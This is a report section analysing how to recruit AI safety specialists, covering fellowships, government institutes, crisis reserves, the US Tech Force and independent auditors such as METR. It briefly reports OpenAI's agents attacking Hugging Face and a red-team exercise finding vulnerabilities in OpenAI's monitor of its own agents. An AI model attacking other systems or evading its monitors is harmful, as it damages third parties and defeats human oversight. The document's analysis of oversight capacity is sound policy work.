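Based on a rough calculation, Chlipala could be right about the most skilled people. A group with ten doctoral students who each take five years produces two graduates a year. To match that, the fellowships together would have to produce more than one person a year who could lead a large proof, and Apart's programme takes only 136 hours. But two graduates a year could not secure thousands of hospitals and utilities. If engineers with a few months' training can do useful work there with AI tools, the bootcamp would be worth funding even if Chlipala won his bet.

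The two agree about a good deal. The post's author replied that no other institution is as effective as a doctoral programme at producing skilled researchers and new foundational research. They disagree more about what the engineers will have to do. The author wants to secure software that people already use, so trainees would have to learn to work out what an old program is meant to do by reading emails and bug reports and talking to the people who run it. Chlipala expects AI to replace much old software, and the need for this skill to fade. He suggests that people could have AI redesign a whole nuclear power station around the simpler goal of producing electricity safely, instead of reconstructing the requirements of one of its control programs.

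That may happen eventually, but a hospital can't wait for someone to redesign its equipment, and regulators may have to approve each change. For the next few years, teaching people to write specifications for old software seems worthwhile. A verification researcher profiled by the Future of Life Institute also calls precise specification the hardest part of the work. Training may not need to take as long as it used to, though. Sergey, whose VERSE lab builds verification tools, wrote in August 2026 that AI lets individual researchers do in weeks what used to take months.

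Both plans would need the same few supervisors. The post warns that a leader for the effort will be hard to find, because senior researchers are often sceptical of AI and professors can't easily take leave. Mentors could be just as hard to find. If there are only a few hundred experts, as Kleppmann guesses, a professor who mentors ten fellows may have less time for doctoral students. The summer school looks like the safest of the three proposals, because it would take less of the experts' time and its participants could later mentor others. A donor could run it first and use it to recruit teachers for the bootcamp.

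### Who is left out

Most programmes that pay enough to live on expect people to move. MATS is based in Berkeley and London, GovAI's fellowships are in London and Washington, and Astra, a five-month fellowship that pays $8,400 a month, is in Berkeley. MATS covers housing and travel and helps with American visas, but it makes offers in the first half of November for a programme that starts on 19 January, so successful applicants have nine to eleven weeks to get a visa and leave a job.

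*Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* is one fellow's account of joining MATS. The writer, who was living in South Africa, applied to every open fellowship and received several rejections before getting an offer from MATS. The writer then resigned from a job and had six weeks to move out of a flat. Someone with children or a sick parent might not have applied.

Remote programmes are easier to join but may not pay. *Opportunities Board* lists Apart's formal-methods fellowship as remote, with a stipend only for participants who request one and explain that they need it. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* describes a three-month remote programme in which participants choose to work from 5 to 20 hours a week. An engineer in Lagos with a full-time job could manage five hours a week, but would learn more slowly than someone in Berkeley with a stipend and free housing. MATS allows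 remote or part-time participation in some cases, depending on the mentor, according to its *Frequently asked questions*.

Applying also takes unpaid time. Someone who applies to five programmes, each with essays and a programming test, could easily spend a working week on them. Local programmes would reduce moving costs, but not the time spent applying. Sydney AI Safety runs a fellowship in Australia and will consider people who haven't taken an AI safety course, provided they already know the main concepts.

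Language is a less obvious barrier. The NDSS Symposium, a computer security conference, offers fellowships to students at universities worldwide but requires them to be proficient in English. MATS asks applicants for two answers of 200 to 600 words, and the unsigned analysis of its selection found that reviewers in effect penalised text that a detector attributed to AI. This could disadvantage second-language speakers who use AI to correct their English. The analysis doesn't report results by first language, so the effect on them is unknown. Its advice to publish a clear policy on AI use would help them.

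Long applications in English are a particular problem for recruiting red-teamers. Microsoft's team could not say how its models behave in less common languages. Native speakers are best able to find out, but some of them would struggle to write such an application. A programme could let them apply in their own language and work with a colleague who writes up the findings.

More training sites abroad would not be enough if graduates had no jobs to return to. An engineer from Morocco who trains in Cape Town may find that no Moroccan hospital has budgeted for a formal-methods specialist, and take a job in London instead. The post on the cyberpocalypse proposes a partial solution in which donors also pay engineers to work inside companies and city governments that ask for help. A donor could arrange a few of these jobs in each country before choosing the trainees.

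## How do public bodies recruit them?

A government can offer a red-teamer influence over policy and legal powers over developers, which few private employers can match. But it usually has to follow rules on pay, nationality and selection that slow hiring. The table compares three public bodies. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models. The EU AI Office enforces the EU AI Act, so it can also demand information from developers and fine them. A dash means the official documents discussed in this section give no figure.

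| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | – | – | 140 (2026) |
| Technical share | – | – | 40 of the 140 work on AI safety |
| Budget | – | About $15 million in 2026; $27 million requested for 2027 | – |
| Technical pay | £65,000–£145,000 | Federal pay ceilings apply | Set by EU staff rules |
| Hiring rules | Specific vacancies and standing calls for interest | Federal rules, with some exceptions | EU citizenship, two EU languages and a test |
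| New posts | Four specific vacancies in October 2026 | 34 requested for AI work in 2027 | About 40 expected in 2027 |

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute can pay specialists more than the usual civil service rate by adding a technical allowance to their base salary. It still pays red-teamers much less than Anthropic does, so people who could work for a frontier developer need a reason other than pay to join.

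The AI Security Institute's advertisements emphasise influence and access. Its *Expression of Interest* calls the institute the "largest and best-funded team" in the world working on advanced AI risks, but gives no headcount or budget. The document also mentions a direct line to the prime minister's office and work with frontier developers. The chance to test models before release could be worth a pay cut to a university researcher, and could also appeal to someone at a developer, who normally has inside access to only one company's models.

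The AI Security Institute can also start looking for candidates before it has a vacancy. In October 2026 its job board listed eight openings, four of which were standing invitations to express interest. The other four were specific posts, including one for a red-teamer who studies alignment. The standing invitations could save weeks when a post opens, because the institute would already have candidates to call.

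Secondments can lower the risk of moving into government, because the university or company keeps a person's job open while they work for a government institute. Secondments suit professors better than employees of frontier developers, whom the institute would have to keep away from tests of their employer's models.

All this describes what the institute can offer, which may not be why people accepted. A survey of recruits and of people who turned down an offer would be better evidence.

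There seems to be no published figure for how long the institute's technical staff stay. News that a few well-known people have left isn't enough to judge this without knowing how many colleagues stayed and where the leavers went. Length of stay strongly affects recruitment. To remain the same size, a team of 100 has to hire 50 people a year if members stay for two years on average, but 25 if they stay for four.

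A reorganisation in 2026 may have made retention harder, though the sources cited here do not prove that anyone resigned. According to Computer Weekly, Andy Burnham's new government decided to disband the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the institute's parent department. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, said that such a change takes 12 months, the equivalent of three generations of frontier models, and asked ministers to make sure the institute could keep up its momentum. By September the minister for AI had a post in both the Cabinet Office and a new business and science department, according to the address on the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). New managers and approval procedures could also delay job offers.

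### CAISI

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 financial year, out of $1.85 billion for its parent agency, NIST, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for more. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's total for the year at about $15 million because CAISI also had a $10 million loan from a federal modernisation fund, spread over two years. IFP estimates that even a limited CAISI, which would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, needs $26 million a year.

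The Trump administration asked for slightly more than that for 2027. A House Science Committee hearing briefing, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), puts the request at $27 million, an increase of about $16 million. Of the increase, $11 million would go towards evaluating American and foreign AI systems for their capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security, and $5 million would pay for research on frontier models and publishing evaluations.

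The request would also fund 34 new AI posts at NIST, though some might be outside CAISI. Dividing the $16 million by 34 gives about $472,000 per post, including computing and other costs. At that rate, $27 million would support about 57 people. This is a rough estimate of CAISI's size, because the briefing gives no current headcount and the money may not match the posts exactly.

The same request would cut NIST's total budget by more than half, to $854 million. Most of the cut would fall on one-off projects and a programme for small manufacturers, so it may not affect CAISI's testing directly. But a small centre depends on its parent agency for support staff such as personnel officers and lawyers, and could hire more slowly if NIST had fewer of them.

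Some members of Congress want a much larger CAISI. Representative Jay Obernolte said the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 showed how urgent CAISI's work was. He had earlier proposed an amendment to raise its funding to $100 million, FedScoop reported, but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. If CAISI published a list of the tests it can't run for lack of staff, Congress would have a better basis for choosing a figure.

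More money would not remove the federal limits on salaries, but it could help CAISI recruit by other routes. In March 2026 the Department of Commerce (2026), which includes NIST, set out procedures for taking on fellows from the US Tech Force, a new federal recruitment programme, through an exception to ordinary competitive hiring.

### Why the EU AI Office struggled to hire

The European Commission puts the AI Office's staff at more than 125. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, cite that figure for late 2025 and describe it as just short of a goal of 140. But Virkkunen (2025), in *Answer for question E-001868/25*, had told the European Parliament that the aim was 202 full-time equivalents by the end of the year. The office was almost 40% short of that target, though the two targets may count different groups of staff.

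In September 2025 the office planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office had 140 staff, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The office had therefore grown by at most about 15 people, less than half the planned increase. Some recruits may have replaced people who left.

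The total also includes many people who do not enforce the AI Act. The office has six units, one of which promotes AI for the good of society. The two units most involved in enforcement, which cover regulation and safety, had 71 staff between them in August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If all 40 posts expected in 2027 go to these units and nobody leaves, they will have 111 staff.

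The office's recruitment problems went beyond a lack of applicants. It advertised for a lead scientific adviser in late 2024 and received dozens of applications, but the post was still empty in May 2025 (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*). The rules the adviser would help apply were due to take effect that August.

Gardhouse and colleagues give several reasons why the office struggles to recruit. It has to follow the Commission's rigid employment rules, its procedures are slow, and it faces pressure to balance recruits from different member states. It probably pays too little to attract the best candidates, and it competes with the member states' own regulators for the same people. These explanations rest partly on press reports, so it isn't clear which matters most.

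The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) required candidates for the 2027 posts to express interest by 8 September 2026 and to register in a separate EU recruitment database. When a post becomes vacant, the office searches the forms for the best matches and may invite those people to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Passing the test doesn't guarantee an offer, and the Commission can postpone or cancel the recruitment if the budget changes.

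Applicants must be EU citizens with a thorough knowledge of one EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another. A red-teamer at the UK institute who holds only a British passport therefore can't apply. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a total of six. A recent graduate might accept that, but an engineer with a permanent job and a family in another country would take a considerable risk. Because of the six-year limit, the office may also lose its most experienced contract staff even if they want to stay.

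The technical profile suits red-teamers well because it covers model evaluation, jailbreaking, security testing and offensive cyber research. It also covers specialists who audit AI systems against legal requirements, which is close to policy engineering, but it does not include formal verification. The roughly 40 posts also include lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, and the Commission doesn't specify how many will be technical.

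The office needs these people more now that its powers have grown. Since August 2026 it has been able to require developers to provide information and, where necessary, access to their models. Without enough evaluators, it might get access to a model but have nobody free to test it.

### Bringing in experts during a crisis

Permanent staff may not be enough in an emergency, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights or an agent spreading across computer networks. LawAI argues that the US government could not afford to keep hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries for such events. It therefore wants the government to be able to call up outside experts within days or weeks. They could be independent researchers or staff from AI companies, universities, federally funded research centres such as RAND, and non-profits such as Redwood Research.

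LawAI identifies three legal routes as the most promising, but each has a serious limitation:

| Route | Advantage | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The home institution and the government can share the cost | Excludes for-profit companies |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Can bring in people from companies | They can't do work that regular agency staff already do |
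| Schedule A appointment | Allows a wider range of work | Has no way to share the cost |

For example, an agency could use the first route to borrow a researcher from Redwood but not an engineer from OpenAI. If it appointed the engineer as a consultant instead, it might be unable to add them to an existing, short-staffed team of evaluators.

Even these routes usually take three to six months. If an agency had started hiring outside experts when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the experts would have arrived between October and January. Security clearance can add to the delay. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and the highest levels can take more than a year. Much of the work would require clearances that only US citizens can obtain, which excludes the many AI experts in America who are not citizens. Past drug use may exclude others.

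Company shares are another obstacle. An engineer with stock options in an AI company may have a conflict of interest when advising the government about that company or its competitors. Selling the shares might resolve the conflict, but few people would want to do that for a month's work.

LawAI recommends that the government prepare several things before a crisis:

- **An inventory of current staff.** Each agency would record who has relevant skills and what clearance they hold.
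- **A national AI reserve corps.** Experts would get their clearances in advance, train together and serve for short periods, with pay and job protection like those of military reservists. LawAI considers the White House, the Energy and Homeland Security departments, and NIST as possible homes for it.
- **Contracts with outside organisations.** The government would keep some experts on retainer and add emergency clauses to existing contracts.
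- **A new hiring authority.** Congress could create one for AI security, or let companies take part in the Intergovernmental Personnel Act.
- **Faster clearances.** Agencies would accept one another's decisions and grant more interim clearances.
- **Better recruiters.** Agencies would employ people who can tell a good AI security specialist from a poor one.

LawAI thinks only the reserve corps might be enough by itself. The corps would address most of the delays, but not the competition for people during the crisis. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the people who knew those agents best worked for OpenAI, which needed them too. OpenAI also had an interest in how the government would describe the company's failure. A reserve corps would therefore need members from several companies and many from outside the industry. The government could test the corps cheaply by calling up 50 reservists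 without warning and counting how many were at work two days later with the necessary clearance.

### The US Tech Force

The US Tech Force is a larger experiment in bringing outside engineers into government, though it fills two-year posts and isn't meant for emergencies. The federal personnel agency, OPM, launched it in December 2025 with partners including Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir. The launch statement doesn't include pay or a hiring target, but Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that recruits could expect $150,000 to $200,000 a year and needed no degree or minimum work experience. OPM wanted about 1,000 people in the first group.

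By February the programme had received 6,000 applications, according to Defense One (2026). OPM then checked candidates centrally and sent agencies shared lists, so that each agency didn't have to run its own competition. FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies* and two later FedScoop articles give the progress that officials reported during 2026:

| Month | Progress |
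|---|---|
| April | More than 700 candidates on the shared lists |
| May | About 200 hired, of whom about 10 had started work |
| June | About 60 at work |
| November | About 500 at work |

The November figure, from FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, is half the original goal but more than two earlier programmes recruited. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*, the previous administration's AI Talent Surge hired about 250 people in a year, and the US Digital Corps had 70 fellows in its 2024 group.

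The central lists sped up only part of the process. An official at the Department of Energy complained in June that getting successful candidates into their jobs still took a long time. An official at the General Services Administration wrote in a post that the preference for military veterans had made hiring difficult, and his agency then temporarily put him on leave. OPM says it will reach its goal.

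The programme also recruits some managers directly from its partner companies. They take unpaid leave and can keep stock that they have earned but do not yet fully own. The Justice Department approved the arrangement, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*. In May about 15 people were being considered for these posts. Keeping the stock makes it much easier for a senior engineer to accept a post, and senior people are the ones AI safety employers find hardest to recruit. But the engineer would still benefit if the company's share price rose, so an agency shouldn't let them evaluate that company's models.

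Tech Force probably does little for AI governance. Its main purpose is to modernise government technology. The housing department's chief information officer, for example, wanted 50 to 100 people for modernisation projects. Officials haven't said how many recruits test AI models or write technical rules. *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent* (Graham, 2026) describes the Pentagon's own recruitment effort within the programme.

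The 500 recruits also replace only a small share of the IT workers the government has lost. FedScoop reported in May that more than 16,500 had left since President Trump took office, about 33 for every Tech Force engineer at work in November. Defense One reports that young workers, the group Tech Force mainly recruits, were among those most affected by the cuts. OPM has since set a goal for early-career workers to make up at least 33% of external federal hires (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

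Because the engineers serve two-year terms, the government would have to find about 500 replacements a year to keep 1,000 at work, unless some of them stayed on. It took almost a year to recruit the first 500. *New Jersey, Virginia Can Lead the Nation By Building ‘AI Resilience Cohorts’* (Soto and Downing, 2026) proposes even shorter placements for state governments, with six technologists serving ten months each.

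### Do agencies already employ suitable people?

All these programmes are based on the assumption that governments have to look outside for talent. In *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce*, Gehlhaus, Hodge and colleagues (2021) argued that the US Defense Department already had many suitable people but failed to identify and use them. The study came from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and MITRE, which runs federally funded research centres.

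The researchers interviewed 31 people in the armed services and the defence secretary's office and found that each service had its own way of looking for AI skills. Some relied on word of mouth or assumed that people in technical careers had the skills, while others built searchable lists or used software to scan personnel files. The first two methods could easily miss a soldier who had taught herself machine learning.

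The researchers also found that about 8% of Americans in technical occupations related to AI worked in public administration in 2018, including about 3% in national security. Four of the ten largest employers of computer and information research scientists belonged to the national security community.

The Defense Department employed many people who might be able to do AI work, but this evidence doesn't show whether they could. The study's definition of technical talent includes electrical and mechanical engineers who would need some extra training, and its wider AI workforce includes staff who buy software. A job code can't show whether an engineer could get past a chatbot's safeguards. The interview evidence is also limited, since 21 of the 31 interviewees came from the Army or the Air Force, and the researchers acknowledge that the sample is not representative.

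The situation has also changed since 2021. The study predates ChatGPT, so it could not have covered people experienced in testing today's models. Many federal technologists have also left government. LawAI's 2025 study found most of the relevant expertise outside government, but it did identify small groups at places such as the national laboratories and DARPA.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Gehlhaus and colleagues asked who could help the Defense Department adopt AI widely, which takes many people with ordinary technical skills. LawAI asked who could respond when a frontier model fails, a job for a few people with unusual skills. Both want agencies to find out what skills their staff have, which is LawAI's first recommendation.

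The argument for using existing government staff is probably strongest for policy engineers. Agencies already employ people who turn security rules into technical controls and know how government works, which many technically strong outsiders do not. The argument also applies to some extent to formal-methods engineers, because DARPA has managed verification projects for years, although managing these projects is different from writing proofs. It is weakest for red-teamers who specialise in frontier models, though an agency's penetration testers might need only a few months of part-time training. The EU already borrows expertise in a similar way, since its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office.

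An agency could test the argument by giving its own technical staff the same practical exercise it gives outside applicants. If 1% of 10,000 employees passed, it would have 100 candidates, about three times the number of new AI posts requested for NIST. It should also record how many of them their current managers would release, because good security engineers are probably already busy.

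## Could independent auditors hire enough of them?

Legislators who doubt that a government can hire enough testers can instead require developers to admit outside auditors, who would employ the specialists. Such an auditor is often called an independent verification organisation (IVO). It is separate from both industry and government, and it checks a developer's compliance with rules or assesses the risk its models pose.

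Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that supporters of independent auditing now worry about finding people to do it. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of the necessary skills, told her that "the AI universe is a very small one".

### What the laws and bills require

Two earlier attempts to require outside audits failed. California's legislature passed SB 1047 with this requirement in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill. The first draft of New York's RAISE Act also required companies to hire an auditor, but the state's governor signed a version without that requirement. The table shows the position in mid-November 2026, as Irwin describes it.

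| Measure | Status | What the auditor would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in July 2026 | Whether a developer keeps its own safety promises |
| Massachusetts, part of the Mass Wins Act | In conference, where the two chambers negotiate a final text | Compliance with the developer's safety practices, every year; the risk of catastrophe from its models, about every four months |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Before Congress, and unlikely to pass in this one | How the largest companies monitor and reduce risk, and whether the very largest do it well enough |
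| A federal bill from Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer | Text not yet published | Not yet known |

California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed a narrower measure, a state register for AI auditors. The register would show how many auditors there are, though it wouldn't require developers to commission audits.

The kind of audit determines which specialists an IVO needs. Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Under a law like the one in Illinois, the auditor has to verify that the developer ran the tests and acted on the results. A policy engineer with access to the records could do most of this. Under the Massachusetts proposal, the auditor also has to judge how dangerous the model is, which is work for a red-teamer. An IVO would need a formal-methods engineer only occasionally, for example to examine a developer's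 proof that its sandbox is secure.

Auditing a company against its own promises is cheaper, but a developer that promises little is easy to audit and will nearly always pass.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence of how much staff time a deeper audit takes is a 2026 review by METR. Anthropic had asked METR to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the review from 12 August to 29 October, or about 28 person-weeks in total.

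METR's team interviewed about 15 members of staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. According to METR's account, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, two Anthropic researchers met the team frequently and spent a lot of time collecting data. METR believes these two know more than anyone else at the company about measuring this acceleration. A company that admits auditors only because the law requires it might be less helpful, and the same review would then take longer.

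METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on tasks with clear instructions about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It found no obstacle likely to stop progress in the following year, but it was not confident about that.

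The review also shows why an auditor has to do more than check whether a company's statements are true. Anthropic's public risk report in August said progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". The company had planned to take stronger security measures if the pace doubled. According to 80,000 Hours, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private data. An auditor who only compared the sentence with the data would have passed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic has since said, in the filing for its stock market listing, that it has crossed its own threshold.

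Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster too.

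The argument that followed was hard for outsiders to settle. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that one of Anthropic's models came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off improvement. Allowing for that, he thought the test scores showed progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part Anthropic had left in, so both could be right. When auditors can't show their evidence, the public has to rely on their competence, and an IVO that hires weak candidates could do harm by reassuring people wrongly.

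METR also wanted to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the planned check midway through the review. An audit law could prevent this by fixing the scope in advance.

### Six people with company laptops

A separate arrangement, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, goes further by giving a team from METR access much like an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has six members, with company hardware, office space and internal tools.

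Staff can talk to the six as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customers' data, legally privileged material and model architecture. The publishing terms are better than in the 11-week review. Anthropic cannot veto a report and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

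Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the six to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents, and wants the group to grow as models become more capable.

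Krell is probably right that six people can't review everything. But six people working there full time for 44 weeks a year would put in 264 person-weeks, more than nine times what the review of AI research took. They also wouldn't have to relearn the company's systems each time. Whether that is enough depends on how many questions a law requires them to answer.

### How many auditors would a law require?

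The number of staff auditors would need is roughly the number of developers, times the reviews each needs in a year, times the person-weeks per review, divided by the weeks one person works in a year. The Massachusetts proposal implies four reviews a year for each developer: one compliance audit and three risk evaluations.

The low case uses the shortest deep exercise that involved more than one person. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks, or six person-weeks in total, attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, and METR published the results in October 2026.

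The high case starts from the 28 person-weeks METR spent on its review at Anthropic. That review covered only one source of risk, so a full evaluation might need four such studies, for example on automated research, cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The numbers of developers are assumptions. Five would cover only the largest American companies, while fifteen allows for a law with a lower threshold.

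| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | 5 | 15 |
| Reviews per developer each year | 4 | 4 |
| Person-weeks per review | 6 | 112 |
| Total person-weeks | 120 | 6,720 |
| Working weeks per person | 44 | 44 |
| Auditors needed | About 3 | About 153 |

METR has around 35 staff, including people who do no testing. In the low case, fewer than a tenth of them could do all the work. In the high case, the country would need more than four organisations of METR's size doing nothing else. Apollo Research, SecureBio, Transluce and the other evaluators could supply some of the 118 people needed beyond METR's staff, but they already have other work.

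Most of the difference comes from the depth of each review, which varies almost 19-fold, while the number of developers varies threefold. The number of auditors a legislature needs therefore depends mainly on how it defines an evaluation. If it leaves the term undefined, understaffed IVOs will have a reason to choose the kind that takes six person-weeks.

The low case leaves out preparation, writing and disputes over redactions. The high case counts the yearly compliance audit as if it were as demanding as a risk evaluation, which it probably isn't, and is based on auditors starting from nothing each time. Four 11-week reviews would fill the working year anyway, so it might work better to place six people permanently with each of fifteen developers, which would take 90 people.

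Experienced staff would probably be harder to find than money. At the earlier estimate of $455,000 a year per evaluator for salary and overheads, the high case of 153 auditors would cost about $70 million a year, roughly as much as METR's recent funding commitments. If each senior auditor can supervise three juniors, about 38 of the 153 would need to be senior, and safety organisations and security employers already struggle to recruit such people.

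A law that takes effect before there are enough of these specialists would produce late or shallow audits. Illinois avoids much of this problem by requiring less. Massachusetts could reduce it by starting with one or two risk evaluations a year at the largest developers and adding others as the IVOs grow.

### How accountants and defence assessors coped

Two American audit systems faced similar staffing questions, with different results. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that supervises auditors, in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Private accounting firms still do the audits. The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least once every three years.

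The PCAOB had a great advantage over any future AI regulator, because accountancy already had professional exams, agreed standards and large firms that trained juniors. Even so, the 2002 law's requirement that auditors examine companies' internal financial controls took effect only for larger companies, in November 2004. Regulators repeatedly postponed it for small ones, largely because of the cost, and Congress exempted them in 2010.

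The Defense Department has had a harder time with its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks how contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. Its first plan, in 2020, would have sent outside assessors to nearly all contractors, but in 2021 the department decided to let most contractors assess themselves. In its 2024 rule, the department still estimated that about 76,600 companies would need an outside certificate, which lasts three years.

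When the requirement began to enter contracts in November 2025, fewer than 100 firms were authorized to issue certificates. With 100 firms, each would have to complete about 255 assessments a year, or more than one every working day. The department therefore spread the requirement over several years, with a second phase due in November 2026.

An AI audit law would cover perhaps fifteen companies rather than 76,600, so it would need far fewer assessors, and that number would be easier to reach. But each AI auditor is harder to train. A defence assessor works through a fixed list of security controls, which a trainer can teach to someone with ordinary experience in computer security. AI auditors have no comparable list for deciding whether a model might deceive its developer.

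Both precedents support starting with the largest companies. The defence programme also suggests that a shortage of auditors can weaken a rule before it takes effect. If fifteen developers tell a legislature they cannot find an auditor, the legislature's easiest response is to let them audit themselves.

### Can a small field stay independent?

A company that pays its auditor can replace it with a more agreeable one. METR avoids this by taking no money from developers, but it still relies on them for access and for free use of their models, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports. METR acknowledges that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access.

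So far METR has criticised Anthropic without losing access. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the report relied on a staff survey that was too small and too loosely worded to provide much evidence about risk. Three months later Anthropic gave METR access for 11 weeks. This is encouraging, but Anthropic is only one company, and it had reasons to look open while it prepared to sell shares. An evaluator with little money and no reputation might be more cautious about criticising a company.

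People also move between auditors and developers. During the 11 weeks, one member of METR's team discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. A larger firm could have taken the person off the project, but in a team of two and a half that would have removed much of the expertise.

American accounting law has stricter rules. It bars an audit firm from selling many kinds of consulting to a company it audits, and the partner in charge must change after five years. A firm must also wait a year before auditing a company whose new finance chief has just left the audit team. The defence programme stops people from assessing a contractor they helped prepare within the previous three years. Each rule would make sense for AI, but each would shrink an already small group of candidates. A year's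 ban on joining an audited developer, for example, might discourage a red-teamer who sees a few years at an IVO as a route to a job at Anthropic. Paying auditors more would offset some of this.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the condition that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture. Large consultancies could supply staff faster than a non-profit can, but lawmakers would have to decide whether an evaluator may sell other services to the developer it evaluates.

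The third difficulty is heavy reliance on METR, which the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk describes as having a "monopoly on trust". Anthropic divides its outside evaluators into three levels according to how much they see and how freely they can publish. METR is the only one at the highest level. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, is at the lowest level and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

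No other evaluator has seen enough to notice any fault in METR's methods. METR's staff disagreed about parts of the 11-week review. An organisation that holds several developers' secrets is also an attractive target for hackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in August. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they searched its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

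The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, is designing standards for audits so that there can be more auditors. With common standards, a newcomer could learn what a competent audit includes, and a regulator could compare two auditors' work. Nat Purser, AVERI's director of US policy, calls continuous auditing "a really intensive ask" but doesn't think the staffing problem is insurmountable if people make a concerted effort.

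Standards would not determine who pays the auditors. To solve this, a public body could collect a fee from every developer the law covers, choose each one's auditor and pay the bill. The PCAOB does only part of this. Listed companies must pay a fee that funds the board, but each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. In the high case, the fee would average less than $5 million a year for each of fifteen developers, which is small compared with what they spend on computing.

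A regulator could also have two organisations study the same question at one developer, without seeing each other's drafts. Repeating a review like METR's would take another 28 person-weeks. The junior auditors on the second team would get experience they cannot get from a course. If the two organisations disagreed widely, the public would also learn how much an audit's result depends on who did it.

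### Government auditors in the meantime

Jacobs told Irwin that the bill she is writing with Beyer would build up the IVOs over time and "have the government do some of that" until they are ready. There is a good case for this, because a government auditor does not need the developer's money or goodwill, and a law can give it the power to demand documents. The arrangement would also give IVOs time to train people before anyone depends on their reports.

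Most people who work on IVOs in the United States are sceptical of government audits, according to Irwin. They expect bureaucracy to make the work too slow, and politics to interfere with its staffing and funding. States, which have passed the only laws so far, also have smaller budgets than the federal government. CAISI would have perhaps 57 staff if Congress grants its budget request. It could then handle the low case easily, but not the high one, even if it stopped all its other work.

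Government auditors would come from the same small group as private ones, so if the government hired METR's evaluators, the total number of auditors would not grow. A transition adds people only if the government trains new ones, for example by pairing two juniors with an experienced evaluator on every audit. Those juniors could later work for an IVO, as tax inspectors sometimes move to accounting firms.

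Congress would also have to decide when the transition ends. A fixed date could arrive before the IVOs are ready, so a better rule would be to end it once at least three independent organisations have each completed a full evaluation alongside the government's and reached similar findings.

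## How far can AI do their work?

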